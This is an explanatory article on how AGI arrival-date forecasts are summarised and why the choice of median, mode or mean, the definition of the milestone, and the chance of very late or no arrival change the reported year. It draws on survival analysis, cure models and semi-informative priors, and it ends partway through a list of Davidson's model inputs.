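# Summarizing forecasts of when AGI will arrive, when it may arrive very late or never

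## What an arrival-date forecast contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting platforms publish estimates of when it will first exist, and most of these reach the public as a single year. A full forecast spreads probability over many possible dates, usually including a long stretch of late ones, and may assign some probability to AGI never arriving. Reducing this to one year requires choosing a statistic, and that choice can move the year by a decade even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

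People rarely say in conversation which statistic their forecast refers to. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a 2026 note on the forum LessWrong, examines the sentence "I have a two-year AGI timeline". Its author at first took the two years to be the average wait, but that average is infinite for anyone who gives AGI even a small chance of never arriving. The two years could instead be the average over only the cases in which AGI does arrive, or the median, the time by which AGI becomes more likely than not to have arrived. The author guesses that most people mean the median, since platforms and surveys that define their figure tend to use it, but allows that some speakers have no particular statistic in mind. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to make timelines look shorter.

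### One forecast, several dates

A milestone is the event whose date is being forecast, such as the arrival of the first AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The arrival date is the day this first happens, say 14 March 2031. In practice the date may be blurry. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can agree that they have climbed through the cloud but still be unable to say which step took them into it.

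A forecaster in 2026 might consider ten futures equally likely. The milestone arrives in 2028 in three of them, and in 2029, 2030, 2031, 2034, 2040, 2052 and 2080 in one each.

- The cumulative probability for a year is the share of futures in which the milestone has arrived by the end of it: 30% for 2028, 40% for 2029, 50% for 2030.
- The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2030.
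- A percentile is the same idea at any other level. The 90th percentile is 2052, because nine futures in ten have seen the milestone by then.
- The mode is 2028, the only year with more than one future in it.
- The mean is the average. The ten waits add up to 120 years, which makes 12 years each and a date of 2038.

So this forecaster can truthfully report a two-year, four-year or twelve-year timeline. The mean is so late because of the last few futures; the one with arrival in 2080 accounts for 54 of the 120 years. No early arrival can offset it, because a wait can't be shorter than zero. Statisticians call the long late side of such a distribution its right tail.

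Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, published a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030. The 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord, who takes these figures from Kokotajlo's published curve, objects to shortening them to "4 years", because almost everyone would hear that as "between 3 and 5 years". Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to a wait of more than 25. Ord also suspects that much of the apparent disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person may say that AGI could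 be here in a few years and another that ten or twenty years is likelier than a few, and both statements are true of Ord's own distribution.

Confusing one statistic with another has already distorted news coverage. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes an example in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the group's old modal year with a figure from a single run of its new forecasting model, with every input at its median value. Such a figure can be far from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. A comparison that starts from the scenario's title year makes the delay look about a year longer than it was.

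Even the correction confused one reader, who asked AI Futures Project in the comments how a superhuman coder could arrive later than AGI, which has to do everything a coder does and more. The post's table listed 2028 as forecaster Eli Lifland's most likely year for AGI and 2033 as Lifland's median for the superhuman coder. The reply was that the first number is a mode and the second a median. The AGI medians were in another row.

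### Reading a cumulative curve

A cumulative curve shows all of this in one graph. Dates run along the bottom and probability runs up the side, from 0% to 100%. The height of the curve at a date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The date at which the curve reaches a given probability is the corresponding percentile. The rise between two dates is the probability of arrival between them, so the mode lies where the curve is steepest. The curve can flatten but never fall, because a milestone that has arrived stays arrived.

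Ord splits Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. The running total gives the height of the curve, which is 28% in January 2029, 63% in January 2033 and 76% in January 2037, leaving a 24% chance that AGI has not arrived by then.

Those numbers are now out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts the chance that the same milestone arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Even the bottom of that range is above the 28% that the old curve reached a year after the start of 2028.

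A curve can level off below 100%. If, in the last of the ten futures, the milestone never arrives instead of arriving in 2080, the mode and the median stay the same. The curve reaches 90% in 2052 and stays there, and the 10% gap above it is the no-arrival probability. This forecast has no 95th percentile, because there is no date by which the milestone has arrived with 95% probability.

### Different milestones under one name

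Two curves are comparable only if they describe the same milestone, and people use "AGI" for many different ones. Changing the definition can shift the median by years even when the forecaster stays the same. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median was mid-2030 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about three years later. On Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts online, the median in a 2026 reading was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

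A definition of AGI that is stricter than another in one respect may be laxer in a different one. The Metaculus definition requires robotic skill, which could make it harder to meet than a test based on remote work. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that it doesn't require pursuing goals over long periods, so an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

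The gaps widen across groups. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert's date was 2050. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compares that with the "AGI 2027" prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which comes with no definition. Lee objects that nobody will know how to score the prediction when the year is over. On some definitions, the date has already passed. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Johnson summarises their view as being that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards.

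The 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore does not measure how much the two sources disagree about AI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, deals with the problem by charting only forecasts whose definitions overlap. This seems sensible, though it leaves out many well-known forecasters.

### Very late, out of range, or never

The far end of a forecast causes a different kind of confusion. A forecast of 2150 gives a late arrival date, while "never" means that AGI will not arrive on any date. A question's date range has to end somewhere, so a forecast can also put probability beyond the last date. That probability has no date attached, and it can include arrival a month after the range ends, arrival centuries later, and no arrival at all.

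On Metaculus, if a question has an "open" upper bound, the probability beyond that bound includes both the chance that the event happens later and the chance that it never happens. The platform's forecasting guide gives the example of "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?", which had an upper bound of 29 March 2022. No booster had flown by then, so the question resolved as "> March 29, 2022", but the booster first flew in April 2023. If a question has closed bounds, forecasters can place probability only on dates inside the range, so they cannot express a belief that the event may never happen.

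An AGI forecast can cover a very long range of dates and still not separate arrival after the last date from no arrival at all. In an older reading of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), a quarter of the probability fell before some point in 2026, half before 2030 and three quarters before 2038. Another 1.7% fell after December 2199, the last date on the scale. That 1.7% covers both arrival from 2200 onwards and no arrival ever, so the users' pooled probability of no arrival was at most 1.7%.

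Offering "later" and "never" as separate answers removes the ambiguity. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, had 21 positions, which ran from 2026 to 2300 and ended with "later" and "never".

### An invented forecast to calculate with

This made-up forecast has all of these features and is simple enough to work through by hand. The milestone has an 80% chance of eventually arriving and a 20% chance of never arriving. If it arrives, the wait in years follows a lognormal distribution with median 10 and log standard deviation 1.

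A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its values vary around the median by multiplication and division rather than by addition and subtraction. If the median wait is 10 years, a wait under 5 years is exactly as likely as a wait over 20. The log standard deviation sets the size of the typical factor. A value of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7, so in roughly two thirds of the cases where AGI arrives, the wait is between 3.7 and 27 years. In 95% of them, it is between 1.4 and 71 years. The distribution suits waiting times because it rules out negative waits and has a long right tail.

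The cumulative probability after *t* years is

F(*t*) = 0.8 × Φ(ln(*t*/10)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The factor 0.8 squeezes the whole curve down so that it can never get past 80%.

The curve starts at zero and stays below 1% through the first year. It reaches 4% after two years, just under 20% after five, and exactly 40%, half of its eventual height, after ten. It then rises more slowly, to 60% at twenty years, 76% at fifty and 79% at a hundred. Over the next nine centuries it gains less than one percentage point as it approaches a limit of 80%.

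At fifty years, there is a 24% chance that the milestone has not arrived. About 4 points of that are the chance that it arrives later, and 20 points are the chance that it never does. A question with a fifty-year range would show only the total. The two parts are set independently. The 20% could fall to zero without changing the long right tail, or the lognormal part could become much narrower while the chance of no arrival stayed at 20%.

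## Why AGI might come very late or never, and which forecasts leave this out

Forecasts give AGI a late date mainly because progress might slow down or because AGI might be harder to build than it looks. The probability that it never arrives has to come from something more lasting, such as a catastrophe or a permanent ban. Forecasting models cover slowdowns and difficulty in detail, but most leave out catastrophes and bans. They therefore estimate when AGI would arrive if neither prevented it, which is narrower than what many readers want to know.

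### Slower growth stretches out the late dates

AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it several times in 2026. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), simulates progress at a leading AI company. The company's AI improves as its computing power ("compute") grows and as its researchers learn to use compute more efficiently. Better AI then speeds up the research, first by taking over the coding and later by choosing which experiments to run. The model's forecast is the spread of arrival dates across many runs with different inputs.

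Some runs end very late because limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment stop compute and research labour from growing at today's pace. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, published Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In this version, human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and 2-fold in 2030, then more and more slowly, reaching 1.25-fold a year in 2058.

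When compute grows slowly, a modest uncertainty about how much AGI needs becomes a large uncertainty about when it will arrive. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether AGI needs a certain amount of compute or ten times as much. A tenfold increase takes less than two and a half years if compute grows 2.6-fold a year, but more than ten years if it grows 1.25-fold a year. So if AGI does not arrive during the years of fast growth, its possible arrival dates spread out over decades.

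New evidence can make a forecaster less certain. One reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning the AI for which a company would give up its human programmers. AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates could widen the uncertainty by moving probability into the years of slow growth.

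Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long a delay might be. They work with METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model the time horizon depends on compute and software, and software improves in proportion to the compute that companies spend on experiments. Both compute and time horizon grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive

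growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon.

Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows.

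The result depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits software progress. That rules out AI greatly speeding up its own development through better software alone, which could prevent a long delay. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open model families. A single slope fitted the relation between compute and time horizon fairly well, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't consider the evidence decisive.

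Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects today's growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to continue until 2030. If growth slows only after that, the early part of an AGI forecast stays the same and only the later dates move further into the future.

### Nobody knows how much progress is enough

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how compute would grow would have to guess how capable an AI must be to count as the milestone. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the level that would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo put that level at completing three-year tasks with 80% reliability, then lowered the task length to one year in the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026. Lifland's December estimate was about 125 years.

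A time horizon of 125 years is a little over five doublings longer than one of three years. At the doubling time of 5.5 months that both forecasters then assumed, the difference adds only two and a half years to the forecast. But if compute growth fell from 2.6-fold to 1.25-fold a year, and growth in the time horizon slowed in proportion, it would add more than ten years.

The model's forecast also depends on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the one before. Kwa found that changing this one input could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and left time horizons out of the simpler version of the model partly for that reason.

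AI Futures Project had similar doubts, writing in a later 2026 update that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. The update added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift, 1.04, it would take about 45 months. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 2028 to 2049.

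### Mixing models keeps the latest dates

Each of the group's forecasters gives a weight to the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods and combines the resulting distributions. If any method in the mixture gives some probability to very late arrival, the combined forecast does too. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 80% weight to a model in which AGI always arrives by 2035, and 20% to a model that gives a 50% chance of arrival after 2060. The combined forecast has a 10% chance of arrival after 2060, all of it from the second model.

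The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made the group somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Forecasters also adjust for whatever their models leave out, which mostly affects the late end of the forecast. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, citing unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

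Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, made a similar change in 2026. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. This left the chance of arrival between those dates at about 20%, but raised the chance of no Automated Coder by January 2035 from a little over 10% to 20%. Halstead's reasons included "unknown unknowns" and the possibility that the AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold everything else back. Halstead also listed reasons for earlier dates, including higher spending on AI than the model assumed.

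### What could stop AGI for good

The shape of a single curve can determine whether a model can produce the answer "never". In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so enough progress always produces an AI that can do all of them. A ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some tasks that humans always do better, which the group considers unrealistic. Kwa's simpler model has that ceiling. Automation of AI research approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecasts the date of 99% automation, with a median in 2032. The forecast date for 100% automation would be "never" in every run, even when AI does nearly all the work.

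Outside the models, AGI could fail to arrive at any date for several reasons.

- It may be impossible to build, or possible in principle but beyond anything people could ever afford. Kokotajlo treats this as something to think through before using a detailed model at all, and concluded that AGI within a decade was a serious possibility.
- A catastrophe may end AI research before AGI exists. If civilisation recovers and research resumes a century later, the result is a late date instead.
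- Governments may ban it and keep the ban in force. A ban that lasts thirty years only causes a delay.
- People may never agree that the definition has been met. If a forecasting question requires "true understanding", say, AI could take over every job in the economy and the question could still stay open.

The disagreement over definitions needs separate treatment because a forecaster can avoid it by choosing a milestone with a clear test, whereas the chance of a catastrophe or a ban remains however the milestone is worded.

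### A race between AGI and a permanent block

To see how much a possible block matters, suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate of 5% a year and a permanent block, such as a ban that no one ever lifts, at a constant rate of 1%. Whichever comes first decides the outcome, a situation statisticians call competing risks.

AGI wins the race with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 5/6. The remaining 1/6 is the no-arrival probability. The cumulative probability of AGI after *t* years is

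F(*t*) = (5/6) × (1 − e^(−0.06*t*)).

The rate in the exponent is 6% because the process ends when either event happens. The question of how long AGI will take now has three defensible answers.

| What the forecaster means | Median wait | Arrival within 20 years | Arrival within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given that AGI arrives | 11.6 years | 70% | 95% |
| Assuming nothing blocks it | 13.9 years | 63% | 92% |
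| Counting the chance of a block | 15.3 years | 58% | 79% |

The median arrival date is earlier "given that AGI arrives" than "assuming nothing blocks it", even though a block is the only thing that can prevent arrival here. This is because the longer AGI would take, the more likely a block is to come first. If AGI would take 5 years, it has a 95% chance of arriving before a block does, but if it would take 50 years, the chance is only 61%. Looking only at futures in which AGI arrives therefore leaves out many of the slow ones. Assuming that nothing blocks AGI includes those futures, so the median is later.

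Medical researchers face the same choice when patients can die before the event under study. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) discusses 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A common method treats the patients who died as if they had left the study, and so estimates how often patients would relapse if nobody died first. Under that method, patients over 30 looked slightly more likely to be cured, though the difference was not statistically significant. But they died without relapsing at about twice the rate of the younger patients, so fewer of them lived long enough to relapse.

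The hypothetical world can still be worth studying. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to d'Alembert and Daniel Bernoulli, who in the 1760s calculated how much longer people would live if smallpox stopped killing them. Someone deciding whether to fight for or against a ban on AGI needs that sort of estimate, while someone planning a career or a pension needs the real-world one.

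The race also assumes that the two risks are independent, which is doubtful for AGI because governments may be most likely to ban it when it looks close. If so, bans would prevent many early arrivals as well as late ones, and the medians in the table would no longer apply.

### Which obstacles published forecasts leave out

The largest surveys of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, ask respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". This assumption rules out a nuclear war or a collapse of research. Whether it also rules out a government ban depends on how each respondent reads it. Respondents who think AGI can't be built can still answer accordingly.

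In 2022 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety used a narrower condition, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". Under it, they gave transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, an 81% chance of arriving by 2100. Without the condition, they gave AGI a 73% chance by 2100. If the two milestones were identical, the gap would imply about a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first, because 73 is 90% of 81. The definitions differ, so this is only a rough guide. A peaceful but permanent ban would count against arrival in both forecasts.

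"Barring" is also ambiguous. It can mean discarding the futures in which a catastrophe comes first, or imagining that the catastrophe doesn't happen and letting those futures continue. In the race above, the chance of AGI within 20 years is 66% if we discard every future in which a block comes first in that period, and 63% if we imagine that the block never happens. The gap is small here because the block is unlikely in any one year.

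Kwa's condition leaves out much more. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". Hitting a wall here means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, no breakthrough in AI design comes along, and companies find nothing new worth spending on. The two exceptions, a wall and a deliberate slowdown, cover most of what could make AGI late. A reader can learn little from the 2036 date about how likely those exceptions are.

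AI Futures Project did not decide until 2026 whether its forecasts should account for political slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts did, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there wouldn't be any. The group then decided that all its forecasts would be for what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", without government intervention to slow it down. It considered this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. This reasoning has some merit, because a reader who disagrees only about the politics can still use the technical forecast.

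But readers then have to account for political delay themselves. Halstead's 80% for an Automated Coder by January 2035 assumes no such delay. A reader who thinks there is a 25% chance that governments will delay it past that date, however hard it is to build, would put the figure at 60%. If governments would step in only when the technology was nearly ready, all of that 25% would fall on futures in which the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive on time, and the figure would be 55%. Anyone who quotes 80% as the overall chance is assuming that such a delay is impossible. The change also makes the group's older forecasts harder to compare with its newer ones, because the people who made the older ones were not all answering the same question.

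### The cure model

Statisticians have been working on the difference between late and never since the 1940s, because some cancer patients relapse after many years and others never do. Their standard tool is the mixture cure model. It divides patients into a share *p* who will never have the event and a remainder who eventually will. The probability of not yet having had the event after time *t* is

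S(*t*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)S₀(*t*),

where S₀(*t*) is the same probability among only those who will have the event at some point. S₀ starts at 1 and falls to 0, so S starts at 1 and levels off at *p*.

For AGI, S(*t*) is the probability that it has not arrived by time *t*, and *p* is the probability that it never arrives. The invented forecast from the previous section has this form, with *p* = 0.2 and a lognormal waiting time for the other 80%.

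The statistician Boag used the same combination in 1949. In records from several English cancer centres, Boag noticed that survival times among patients who died of the disease were roughly lognormal. Boag reasoned that if most patients had been treated early, a large group would still be alive and free of symptoms ten years later, and some of them must be permanently cured. Boag fitted the model to 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues later reanalysed these data and found that the survival curve levelled off at about 30% (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). Berkson and Gage (1952), in *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment*, fitted a two-parameter curve to data on breast and stomach cancer patients. *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* notes that researchers have since applied cure models outside cancer, to subjects such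 as loan defaults and the time couples take to conceive.

### Why data up to a finite date cannot separate late from never

A patient who is well at the end of a study may be cured or may relapse the year after. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls the two cases "observationally indistinguishable" if the study ends too soon. According to the tutorial, if we knew the entire survival curve out to infinity and assumed a standard family such as the lognormal for S₀, only one value of *p* would be possible. But estimating *p* from data that stop at some date also requires that the study run long enough for nearly everyone who will ever have the event to have had it.

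Comparing the invented forecast with a second one shows how serious this is. In the second forecast, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and the wait is lognormal with a median of 14.4 years and a log standard deviation of 1.23.

| Years from now | Arrival probability, 20% never | Arrival probability, 0% never |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 38% |
| 20 | 60% | 61% |
| 50 | 76% | 84% |
| 100 | 79% | 94% |
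| No limit | 80% | 100% |

The two curves stay within two percentage points of each other for the first twenty years, so even someone who could watch a few hundred copies of the world for that long would struggle to tell which forecast was right. One test that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe requires S₀ to fall below 5% of S before the study ends, which takes about 100 years for the invented forecast.

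Stopping too early usually makes "never" look too likely, because the method counts late cases as cured. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) warns that this can make a treatment look better than it is. *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up* compares early and later analyses of six leukaemia trials and finds that in four of them, the cure model estimated higher average survival in the early analysis.

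A flat stretch in the curve does not settle the matter either. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in waves, and ended the study during a quiet period. The survival curve levelled off at around 55%, and standard tests indicated that some patients were cured and that the study was long enough, although nobody in the simulation was cured. When the study ran on to the next quiet period, the curve levelled off again at about 25%, and the tests indicated the same things. They conclude that "nothing is known beyond the last time of censoring", meaning the last date on which anyone was still under observation. AI progress has also had quiet periods, so a similar pattern is plausible for AGI.

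We can estimate *p* from a short study if we assume something about the shape of the tail. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2018) compares how much the cumulative curve rises over successive periods, each longer than the last by the same factor. It assumes that the rises keep shrinking by a constant ratio, and adds up all the future ones. With each period twice as long as the one before, this method gives a no-arrival probability of 5% from the first 40 years of the invented forecast's exact curve, and 18% from the first 80. The true value is 20%. The estimates are too low because a lognormal tail shrinks faster than the method assumes, which someone who saw only the first 40 years would not know.

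AGI forecasters have much less data than medical statisticians, who can study many patients, some of whom have relapsed. There is only one history of AI, and until AGI arrives, it contains no arrivals from which to estimate S₀, let alone *p*. Any estimate of the probability that AGI never arrives therefore has to be based on arguments about physics, politics and catastrophe.

A forecaster's starting assumption also determines how they should revise their forecast if AGI takes a long time. If twenty years pass without AGI, someone who began with a 20% chance of "never" should raise it to 51%, because "never" accounts for 20 of the roughly 40 percentage points that remain. Someone who began with the other forecast, which gives "never" no chance, should keep it at zero and expect AGI within about another 21 years.

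## Why an average arrival date can be infinite or unstable

If a forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving, even one in a million, their average wait for AGI is infinite. The average can also be infinite for a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive, if they put enough probability on very late dates. Even a finite average may depend mostly on a few extreme cases.

### The average wait is an area

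As before, S(*t*) is the probability that the milestone has not arrived after *t* years. The mean wait is the area under this curve:

mean wait = ∫₀^∞ S(*t*) d*t*.

To see why, we can draw the ten equally likely futures from the first section as a stack of bars, with the longest at the bottom. Each bar is one tenth of a unit high and as long as that future's wait. The total area of the bars is the sum of the waits divided by ten, which is the mean. The height of the stack at time *t* is the share of futures still waiting, S(*t*).

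During the first two years, AGI has not arrived in any of the ten futures, which adds 2 years of area. During the third year, seven futures are still without AGI, which adds 0.7. From year 26 to year 54, only the future with arrival in 2080 is still without it, which adds 2.8. With the periods in between, the total is 12 years, the same mean as before.

Now suppose the milestone never arrives in that last future. Its bar has no end, so the curve levels off at 10% and each further century adds 10 years of area. In the invented forecast, which levels off at 20%, each century adds at least 20 years. The area grows more slowly when the no-arrival probability is lower, but it still grows without limit if that probability is above zero.

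The mean is useless for comparing forecasts that give some chance to AGI never arriving. A forecast that gives a 99% chance to AGI next year and 1% to never has the same infinite mean wait as one that gives 1% to next year and 99% to never.

### Infinity or a missing value

Mathematicians can treat "never" as a point at infinity, later than every date. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), a paper on why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still, does this for objects that might last forever. Any chance of lasting forever then makes the mean infinite. Ord writes that the median becomes infinite too, but it stays finite if that chance is below 50%.

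The alternative is to leave the arrival date blank if the milestone never arrives. The mean over all futures is then undefined, because a blank can't be averaged with a number. A forecaster can still average the futures that do have a date, but that average measures something different and can move in the wrong direction. When the tenth future had arrival in 2080, the average date was 2038. If that future instead has no arrival, the other nine waits add up to 66 years, or 7.3 years each, so the average date moves five years earlier, to 2033, even though the forecast now says AGI is less likely to arrive.

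For forecasting, treating "never" as an infinitely late arrival date seems the better convention. It reflects that "never" is worse than late for anyone waiting, and forecasters can still use medians and other percentiles.

### An infinite average when AGI is certain to arrive

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If the rate is λ, then S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), and the area under the curve, which is the average wait, is 1/λ. The average wait is 20 years at a rate of 5% a year and 1,000 years at 0.1%.

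A forecaster who doesn't know the rate must average 1/λ over every rate that seems possible. Rates close to zero have very long average waits, so they can dominate the result even if they are unlikely. Ord considers the case where every rate between zero and some maximum *K* is equally likely. After a long time, S(*t*) is close to 1/(*Kt*). This falls to zero, so the event is certain to happen eventually, but it falls so slowly that the area under the curve, which equals the average wait, is infinite.

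Ord also shows that this slow decline eventually becomes much faster if the rate is known to be above some minimum. The mean is then finite, but it depends on the minimum. Suppose the rate is between a minimum and 10% a year, with all values equally likely. If the minimum is one in ten thousand a year, the mean wait is 69 years. At one in a hundred thousand it is 92 years, and at one in a million it is 115. No forecaster has evidence that could distinguish between these minimums. The median is about 16 years in all three cases.

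A convenient way to describe an unknown rate is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over it gives

S(*t*) = (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a*.

According to an online explanation also called *The Lindy Effect*, updating on *t* years without the event changes *b* to *b* + *t* and leaves *a* the same. So *b* behaves like a count of years without success. Smaller values of *a* put more probability on rates close to zero. The area under the curve is *b*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1, and infinite if *a* is 1 or less.

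AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years of effort by 2026. Someone who considered every rate equally likely in 1956, and has since learned only that AGI has not arrived, now has *a* = 1 and *b* = 70, so S(*t*) = 70/(70 + *t*). The median wait is 70 years (2096), and the 90th percentile is 630 years (2656). The area under S up to time *t* is 70 × ln(1 + *t*/70), which has no upper limit, so the mean is infinite.

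Small changes to *a* hardly affect the median but have a huge effect on the mean:

| *a*, with *b* = 70 | Median wait | 90th percentile | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 years | 151 years | 70 years |
| 1.1 | 61 years | 498 years | 700 years |
| 1.01 | 69 years | 614 years | 7,000 years |
| 1 | 70 years | 630 years | infinite |
| 0.5 | 210 years | 6,930 years | infinite |

Between *a* = 1.1 and *a* = 1.01, the median moves by 8 years and the mean by 6,300.

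The table also shows an ambiguity in the rule of thumb that something will probably last as long again as it already has. The time so far always equals the mean remaining wait when *a* = 2 and the median remaining wait when *a* = 1. Ord points out that no single distribution can satisfy both the mean and median versions of the rule.

A constant rate may be a poor model of AI, because companies keep spending more on research and compute. Ord considers rates that grow as a power of time, with only their overall scale unknown. Any such growth makes the mean finite. For example, if the rate grows in proportion to time, S(*t*) eventually falls as 1/*t*². Exponential growth removes the heavy tail. But the rate would have to keep growing until AGI arrived, possibly for centuries, and today's growth in compute probably can't last more than a few years.

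The mean is still infinite even though the Earth will not stay habitable forever. If AI research has to end at some distant date, the futures in which AGI would have arrived after that date become futures in which it never arrives. The curve then levels off just above zero, so the area under it, which equals the mean, is infinite.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used a distribution with this kind of tail in a 2013 working paper on predicting AGI. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they were forecasting when people would have a clear idea of how much progress was still needed, not when AGI would arrive.

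Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the unknown-rate approach much further and applied it to AGI. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He considers what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

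The starting point is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. When the rule is applied to AGI, each year is a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success is assumed to be the same in every trial but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%.

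Davidson rejects that figure because the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. So Davidson lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster loses confidence after failures. Fewer virtual successes mean faster updating.
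- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial definition says what a trial is. It can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or a 1% increase in the most compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system.

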